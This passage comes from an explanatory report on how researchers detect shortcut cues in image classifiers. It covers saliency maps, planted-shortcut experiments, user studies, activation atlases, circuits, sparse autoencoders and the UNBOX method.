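This is good evidence that a saliency method can expose an unsuspected shortcut in a neural network, though a person still had to look at the group and recognise the padding. SpRAy compares maps square by square, so it should work best for cues that stay in one place, such as a tag or a border. An arm can be anywhere in a photograph of a dumbbell, so maps that mark arms might not form a group.

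### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the bad classifier in the often-repeated story about huskies and wolves, to see whether people would notice the problem. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom.

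The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME maps of the same photographs. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

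The maps clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, and the two mistakes were strong hints, which may be why 12 students thought of snow without any map. Answering the same questions twice may also have made some students more suspicious. Because the students never judged a sound classifier, the study can't show whether maps help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or just lower their trust in both.

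### Hospital markings in X-rays

Medical researchers have more often started with a suspicion. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to test whether networks trained at some hospitals work at others. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and National Institutes of Health X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

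To test whether the network was using differences between the hospitals, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, and the test required neither a saliency map nor any idea of what in the image identified the hospital.

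The case is better known for a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that shows up in a corner of the X-ray. Mahmood and colleagues (2021) write that the pneumonia system had unexpectedly learned to identify such tokens, which they call obvious in hindsight. But the published heatmaps that mark the token came from a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. That network could also do so without the token. In a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 of the 49 squares in the heatmap were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

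Zech and colleagues noticed another set of cues only by looking through the X-rays themselves. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the inpatient wards, and its images had inverted colours and distinctive text. A network could tell the two departments apart without error.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts because many teams had trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources could then help a network predict the label. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that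 label the patient's left or right side.

They also trained image generators to alter a negative X-ray until it resembled the positive ones, and the reverse. The generators changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but they also often added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. Since the generators learned from the two collections of X-rays and not from the detectors, these changes show which cues were available to the detectors. The detectors usually gave the altered images the opposite label, so the changes together affected their output, but this test doesn't show which individual changes did.

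DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested the markers separately. Swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The random patches served as a control, because pasting in any patch might change the prediction.

People may know that a classifier uses a shortcut without being able to identify the cue. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes removing several known differences between image sources, including the mix of children and adults, and cropping the images to the lungs. The networks still used something specific to each source. The paper offers only possible explanations, such as how patients were positioned or traces left by a particular machine.

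### Planting a shortcut and keeping it secret

Published successes don't show how many shortcuts researchers missed, but planting known shortcuts in the training data makes the misses countable. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands (to estimate age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children who had not reached puberty.

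They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. If $\hat y(x)$ is the label the network gives image $x$, and $x^{c}$ is the same image with cue $c$ added, the spurious score for class $j$ is

$$\Pr\big[\hat y(x^{c}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big].$$

The score is the chance that adding the cue changes another label to $j$. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The planted cues were extreme examples of what this report calls harmful shortcuts.

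The researchers compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM). They treat scores from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of average scores across the three datasets. The middle column covers plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Comparison | Cue | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
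| Known cue: spurious network's map of an image with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue | Tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| | Blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown cue: spurious and normal networks' maps of an image without the cue | Tag | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm: normal and spurious networks' maps of an image with the cue | Tag | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
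| | Blur | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| False alarm: normal network's map of an image with the cue, against the ideal map | Tag | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps of spurious networks marked it fairly well, but so did the maps of normal networks. On the dog photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.79 against the ideal map for networks that relied on the tag and 0.77 for networks that ignored it. Plain gradients scored lower for networks that relied on the tag (0.71) than for those that ignored it (0.76). Someone who saw a bright tag on one of these maps would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

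The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. A high score is bad because it means the spurious network's maps look normal. Guided backpropagation scored high, but the other three methods scored only 0.22 to 0.42, so their maps did differ between the two kinds of network. Adebayo and colleagues still count this as a failure. They may be right, since a user has only one network and no normal one to compare it with. Two normal networks trained from different starting weights might also give quite different maps, and without a score for such a pair it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the shortcut.

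### Why the map stays blank

A saliency map is unlikely to reveal a shortcut if the image doesn't contain the cue. Let $t$ be how visible a tag is, from 0 to 1, and suppose the class score includes the term $5\max(0,\, t - 0.5)$. When the tag is fully visible, the gradient for $t$ is 5, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns the tag 2.5. When there is no tag, both values are 0, because the neuron that detects the tag is inactive and no small change to the image would activate it. A network that ignores tags would also give 0 for both.

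The choice of class matters for a similar reason. The planted tag was evidence for only one class, so a saliency map for another class may not mark the tag even when it is clearly visible.

The maps did not reveal background blur even when it was present. Gradient maps tend to follow edges, which blurring removes. An ideal map would mark the whole background, but even that might not help much, because it would show only where the cue is. A person who saw the background highlighted behind a beagle would probably suspect the grass or the sofa before the blur.

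### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that aren't maps. Concept scores, from a method called TCAV, measure how much a class depends on something the user names. The user collects images that contain it, such as X-rays with tags, and trains a simple classifier to separate their activations $h$ in one layer from those of other images. The weights of this classifier give a direction $v$, and the score comes from the sensitivity

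$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h} \cdot v,$$

which is how fast the class score rises as the activations move in that direction. The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by how much each one influenced a given prediction.

When the researchers tested for each shortcut by name, concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only for parts of the hand, such as the wrist, the scores were similar for spurious and normal networks. A related method, which finds concepts automatically by dividing images into segments, picked out the tag as a segment in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

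In the user study, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
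|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No uninformed group rejected the spurious network, whatever explanation it saw. Among the informed groups, only those shown concept scores rejected it. Concept scores require someone to name the cue, so this result is little evidence that they help people find an unknown one.

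Explanations may still have helped a little. Uninformed people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated the spurious network 3 and the normal one 4, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who gives that rating might well approve the classifier for use. One-point differences also deserve caution, because informed people who saw only predictions preferred the spurious network.

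### Traces that a program can find and people can't

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They replaced the user with a second program, trained to tell whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network. The explainer divergence score is this program's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

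For each cue (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the program on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. On the second set, accuracy stayed above 98% even for images that had no cue and belonged to an unaffected class, although people could see nothing unusual in the maps for those images.

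The planted shortcut had evidently changed how these networks processed unrelated images. But the program was trained on 140 example networks, half of which had the exact shortcut it was meant to detect. A person who wants to check one classifier for an unknown cue has no such examples. The result would be more useful if a program trained on networks that rely on squares and stripes could also detect one that relies on noise, or better still, a photograph classifier that relies on arms.

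Cardozo and colleagues also found a fault in the earlier measures. They constructed ideal maps, which marked the cue perfectly for spurious networks, and maps of random noise. On the measure for unknown cues, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise maps 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished them. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had reported that two random images have a similarity close to zero. The constant $C$ in the SSIM formula may explain the disagreement, because almost any two maps get a high similarity score when their values are very small compared with $C$. SSIM scores from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the maps have the same scale.

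### Which images to inspect, and for which class

When someone already suspects a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making maps of images that contain it, for the class it is supposed to favour. To check whether a classifier mistakes arms for dumbbells, an investigator would look at "dumbbell" maps of photographs with arms in them. Inspecting "barbell" maps, or photographs of dumbbells on the floor, could miss the shortcut. Because of the false alarms, it also helps to make the same maps for a network trained on data in which the cue is equally common in every class. If both networks' maps mark the arm, they aren't evidence of a shortcut.

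When investigators have no particular shortcut in mind, the photographs that the classifier wrongly labels "dumbbell" are a good place to start. They contain no dumbbell, so something else in them must have produced the label, and the map for the wrong label is the one to inspect. An ordinary test set may have very few of these photographs, so running the classifier on a large outside collection is worthwhile. The students' guesses about snow suggest that mistakes can be informative even without maps.

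Correctly labelled photographs are worth checking too, because a shortcut may never cause a mistake. A handful of maps could miss a tag that appears in a fifth of the photographs. With ten photographs chosen at random, the chance that none has the tag is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and for a cue in one photograph out of fifty it is about 82%. Sampling from every source, scanner or photographer raises the chance of finding a cue, as does averaging or grouping the maps. Generated class images avoid the sampling problem, and they helped find the hummingbird feeder in the large searches of ImageNet. None of the user studies here tested whether people who had not been told about a cue would notice it in such an image.

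Some checks can reveal a shortcut without anyone naming the cue first. One is to test the classifier on data from somewhere else, as Zech and colleagues did, although DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut can work there too. Another is to hide the object, as Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did when they covered the medically relevant parts of chest X-rays and retinal photographs and tested whether networks could still classify them. If a network still beats chance with the lungs hidden, it must be getting information from elsewhere, possibly from the outline of the mask. These checks are more promising than heatmaps for cues with no location, such as blur and compression. If they show that a network is using something it shouldn't, researchers can start looking for the cue in the data's history, including who took the images, what equipment they used and how the images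 were processed.

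## From class images to neurons, circuits and learned features

Researchers can also look for cues that nobody has named in the network's layers between the pixels and the class score. A class image may show an arm, but not which neurons respond to arms or how their activations raise the score for "dumbbell". Olah and Mordvintsev, who had worked on the 2015 dumbbell pictures, studied these questions with several colleagues, mostly in GoogLeNet, which they also call InceptionV1.

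### A picture and a share of the score for every channel

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the 2018 article from Google, joins feature visualisation to attribution, the method behind saliency maps. For a given photograph, a program lists the most active channels in a layer and shows the generated picture for each. Instead of a channel number with an activation of 4, the user sees a floppy ear. The program then estimates how much channel $j$ adds to the score for class $k$:

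$$c_{kj} = \sum_{u,v} A^j_{uv}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial A^j_{uv}},$$

where $A^j_{uv}$ is the channel's activation at row $u$ and column $v$. This is the gradient times the input, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. For a photograph of a labrador, it shows that a floppy-ear channel adds to the score for "Labrador retriever", and a heatmap of that channel shows where the ear is.

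This helps when a Grad-CAM map is too coarse to separate a hand from the bar it grips. If the network has one channel for hands and another for bars, each channel gets its own share of the score.

The estimate is exact in the layer just before the class scores, because each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. In earlier layers it has the usual weakness of gradients, which are zero once the score is saturated. The article acknowledges that interactions between inputs can make attribution unreliable, but argues that attribution between neighbouring layers is sound.

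A layer can also have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, which is far too many to look at individually, so the researchers grouped neurons that tend to be active together. Each set of groups applies only to the photograph it came from.

### Activation atlases and the baseball test

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, went from one photograph to a million. Their program makes an atlas of a layer in four steps:

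1. It runs a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and records the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position in each.
2. It arranges these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. It lays a grid over the map and averages the lists in each cell.
4. It generates a picture for each average and labels it with the class that the average supports most.

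For an average list $v$, the generated picture should make the list $h$ at one position of the layer as large as possible on the measure

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}.$$

With $n = 0$, strong activations in only some of the right channels can score well. A larger $n$ gives more weight to activating the channels in the right proportions.

One region of the atlas for a middle layer shows people, although ImageNet has very few classes for people. The labels in that region include "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". They suggest that activations for people count towards the things people hold and wear, which extends the suspicion about dumbbells to more classes. This evidence is tentative, since Carter and colleagues warn that the labels can be chaotic in a layer this early.

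They did test other leads. To compare two classes, they plotted activations by how much more each one supports one class than the other. In the plot for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball, and the class it supported most was "baseball". They concluded that the network used the same detector for a ball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale should change the label to "great white shark". It did, and when they made the ball bigger, the label became "baseball".

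They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the predicted class in about two out of five photographs. When they chose the best corner and size for each photograph, the rate rose to about half. They also compared the patches with squares of random noise, because any patch can change a label by covering part of the object.

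This is some of the best evidence that generated pictures can lead people to a cue they hadn't suspected. But the people were experts using their own tool, and they tested only one network. They also report that some comparisons gave no useful patch and some pictures led to patches that had no effect. The success rate therefore doesn't show how many of an atlas's suggestions are right.

With the baseball, the network confuses two things that look alike. This isn't a shortcut in the usual sense, because baseballs don't appear with sharks in photographs. Noodles are closer to a shortcut. They appeared on the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan", and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for the original class less than the other patches had.

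An atlas can also miss rare cues. A million photographs give about 1,000 positions per class. If 15% of hummingbird photographs show a feeder and the feeder fills a tenth of the frame, only about 15 of the million positions fall on feeders, and averaging could easily hide them. Restricting the atlas to one class helps, but the pictures still depend on the grid size and on how the program arranges the map.

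### A car detector made of wheels and windows

An atlas shows what a layer responds to, but not how the network computes those responses. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided that problem into two steps, first understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a small set of features and the weights between them. A feature here is usually a single neuron, but can be a combination of neurons.

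One example is a neuron in a middle layer of GoogLeNet that responds to cars. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights connects each earlier channel to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. Researchers can interpret these weights once generated pictures and photographs have shown that one earlier channel responds to wheels and another to windows. The weights then show that the car neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of the image region it covers and windows at the top.

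Reading the weights can show whether a neuron that responds to cars also responds to wheels alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that windows at the top add 2, wheels at the bottom add 2, and the neuron subtracts a constant before replacing negative results with zero. If the constant is 1, a car gives 3 and wheels alone give 1. If it is 3, a car gives 1 and wheels alone give 0. In both cases, the generated picture that activates the neuron most contains wheels and windows, so it doesn't show whether wheels alone are enough.

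This answers the question for only one step of the computation. The wheel channel might also respond to other round things, and the car neuron has many smaller connections that nobody has explained. To find out whether an arm alone would produce the label "dumbbell", a researcher would have to follow the computation through every layer up to the class score.

*Zoom In* is clearest about evidence in the case of curve detectors, which are neurons in an earlier layer that respond to curves at a particular angle. It lists seven kinds:

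- Images generated for the neuron contain curves.
- Photographs that activate it strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect ones.
- Artificial images of curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners don't do so strongly.
- Rotating a photograph lowers its activation and raises that of the detector for the next angle.
- Its weights from simpler curve detectors are themselves arranged along a curve.
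- Later neurons that use it respond to things with curves, such as circles and spirals.
- Weights that a person sets by hand, following this explanation, produce a neuron that behaves much like the original.

The last test is the most demanding, because a wrong or badly incomplete explanation would probably produce a neuron that behaves differently. The generated image is only one item on the list, which matters because later work found that such images gave people no better grasp of causes than photographs did. Olah and colleagues claim only to have shown that any other stimuli that activate the neuron are rare or have weaker effects. The evidence for the car neuron is thinner, because *Zoom In* describes its weights but not this full set of tests.

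### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Reading weights works only if each neuron has one meaning, and *Feature Visualization* had already reported evidence against that in 2017. Its varied set of generated pictures for one GoogLeNet neuron showed cats, foxes and car bodies. *Zoom In* describes the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. These don't seem to share a hidden property, because the pictures show whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny bodywork.

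Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. This also makes shortcuts harder to find. If a neuron responds to both arms and metal pipes and has a large weight for "dumbbell", either could be a shortcut, or neither if another neuron cancels the effect.

The car circuit suggests why these neurons exist. GoogLeNet has a fairly pure car detector in one layer, but in the next it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they believe it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

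Two neurons can represent three kinds of object. Suppose a dog gives them activations of (1, 0), a cat (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). A later neuron that adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero gives 1 for a car and 0 for a dog or a cat. A photograph of a dog with a cat also gives 1, so the arrangement works only if dogs and cats seldom appear together.

### Sparse autoencoders

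Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the GoogLeNet work "the original project of mechanistic interpretability", a field that tries to work out the algorithms inside networks. Researchers who study language models adopted the idea of a circuit and also ran into superposition. They made progress on it with sparse autoencoders, and some now trace circuits through replacement models, in which learned features replace neurons. Researchers have since applied both tools to vision models.

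A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of another. It approximates each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present (never below zero), and $b$ is a constant list. There are usually more features than neurons. In the basic version, training minimises

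$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

so the features have to reproduce the activations while adding up to as little as possible.

In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could represent a car, (1, 1), as a dog plus a cat, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. With a third direction halfway between the two, it needs only one feature of strength 1.41, so if cars are common, the penalty favours a separate car feature. An image of a dog with a cat would also activate that feature, because its activations are identical to a car's.

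Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. *Zoom In* describes the curve detectors as together covering every angle, but Gorton points out that no neuron responded to some angles. Some of the learned features did respond to these angles, as Gorton confirmed with artificial curves. One neuron that responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

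Another neuron responded to curves at two very different angles. It split mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both curves. When Gorton raised $\lambda$, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve ones grew stronger. This suggests the double-curve feature was a failure of the method, but also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

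Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test, and they all come from layers well before the cat-and-car neuron. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied later layers, focusing on the separate branches within each GoogLeNet layer. Gorton had found that many features are spread over several branches, and an autoencoder trained on a single branch can't fully recover those features.

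#### Features in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is the largest survey of such features in transformers. It covers about 6,600 features, labelled by hand, from every layer of an ordinary classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. Early features respond to colours and lines, and later ones to things such as the foreheads of various animals. Some respond to curves at particular angles, as in GoogLeNet.

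The researchers and 16 people from outside the field also rated how easy neurons and features were to interpret, without knowing which was which. Both groups found features easier in every layer. Such ratings are a weaker test than asking people to predict activations, because a picture can seem to have an obvious theme and still mislead.

*From Activation to Intervention* tests prediction using an AI model instead of people. For each of 1,000 features from recent vision networks, GPT-5.6-Terra had to choose which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. The table shows the percentage it got right on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%.

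| Evidence about the feature | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| The same, plus reconstructions with the feature turned down and up | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Using the reconstructions alongside both kinds of photograph raised the score by 1.1 to 1.8 points for birds and cars, but made almost no difference on ImageNet. Even with the best evidence, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time, though the researchers had deliberately paired photographs that were alike overall.

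There is no agreed way to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test developed for language models. One language model describes a feature from captions of image patches, and the same or another model uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The test scores didn't correlate with standard measures such as sparsity or reconstruction error, and those measures didn't correlate with one another. An autoencoder that scores well on the standard measures may therefore still have features that people can't understand.

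### From "freight car" to graffiti

The 2025 transformer study also used its features to trace shortcuts. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every patch, called the residual stream. The researchers replaced this list with learned features at each layer and estimated how much feature $u$ in one layer affects the class through feature $d$ in the next:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u').$$

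Here $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset, and $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes. Subtracting the average removes the effect of any cue that raises every class score equally. For example, a graffiti feature might have an activation of 4 when its median is 0. If each unit of that activation raises a freight-car feature by 0.5, and each unit of the freight-car feature raises $m$ by 2, the result is 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4.

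The program starts at the last layer and keeps the few features with the largest effects. It then finds the features in the previous layer that affect those most, and repeats this back to the first layer. For a photograph of a freight car, the freight-car feature near the end of the network drew on features for graffiti, a container and a wheel in the layer before. This is much like the car detector of 2020, except that graffiti isn't part of a freight car.

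Across 1,500 photographs, circuits made of features accounted for an average of 94% of the ordinary classifier's score, compared with 61% for circuits made of neurons. The estimates are based on gradients, so they can miss a cue whose effect has levelled off. The circuits also skip the attention layers, so they don't show how information moves between patches.

To test whether the graffiti feature mattered, the researchers removed it. They did this for seven classes in all, each time removing one feature they had found in a single photograph. The measure from Spurious ImageNet, the AUC for telling real examples from photographs of the cue alone, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, which uses all the training photographs of a class, reached 0.917. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

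That small drop in accuracy could hide a much larger one in the seven classes. A drop of 0.1 points is 50 of the 50,000 validation photographs, and the seven classes have only 350 between them. If all the losses fell in those classes, accuracy on them would have dropped by about 14 points. Separate accuracy figures for freight cars with and without graffiti would settle this.

The researchers also knew which shortcuts to look for, since earlier work had reported them in all seven classes, and they chose photographs that contained the cue. The result is good evidence that a learned feature can isolate a shortcut well enough to remove it, but it remains untested whether someone reading such a circuit would notice a shortcut they hadn't heard of.

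### UNBOX: a class's cues in words

Circuits require full access to the network, which users of a commercial service don't have. *UNBOX* needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns. It is a form of activation maximisation in which the program changes a written description instead of pixels:

1. An image generator draws the current description, starting from "a picture of a random object".
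2. The classifier returns the probability of the target class for that image.
3. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and turns the result into a short instruction, for example to make small adjustments or to change the subject.
4. One language model suggests edits, and another rewrites the description in at most 20 words.

The program also takes words from the most successful descriptions, has the generator draw each one alone, and ranks the words by the probabilities their images get. ResNet-50's "snorkel" class often responded to water, waves or sea animals instead of the snorkel. GoogLeNet's atlas for the same class had also shown ocean and underwater scenes. The similar results from two different networks suggest that the cue comes from the training photographs they share. Scenes of typing were enough to activate a transformer's "space bar" class,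 whether or not the key was visible.

Drawing a picture from a word alone roughly tests the cue without the object. But a picture of "gym" will often contain dumbbells, so someone has to check the images before concluding that the gym alone triggers the class.

The main scores measure how well the top five words match the class name, over 30 ImageNet classes. On the transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49 and CLIPDissect, a method that uses the network's weights and a set of photographs, scored 0.27. On ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64 and CLIPDissect scored 0.77. The researchers acknowledge that matching the class name is the wrong target for finding shortcuts, because an accurate description of a classifier that relies on water should mention water and would score lower for it.

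A more relevant test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. Starting from "a picture of a bird", UNBOX produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. The researchers used these words to sort the training photographs into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. The words had evidently captured the background cue, although using them this way required the training photographs.

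Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a class that needs the full 1,000 steps takes about four hours. At that rate, all of ImageNet would take nearly six months.

UNBOX also can't find features that can't be described in words. It failed on "howler monkey", a class whose photographs often show dense leaves with subtle patterns of texture and shape. Changing the description barely affected the probability, so the program had little to guide its next attempt.
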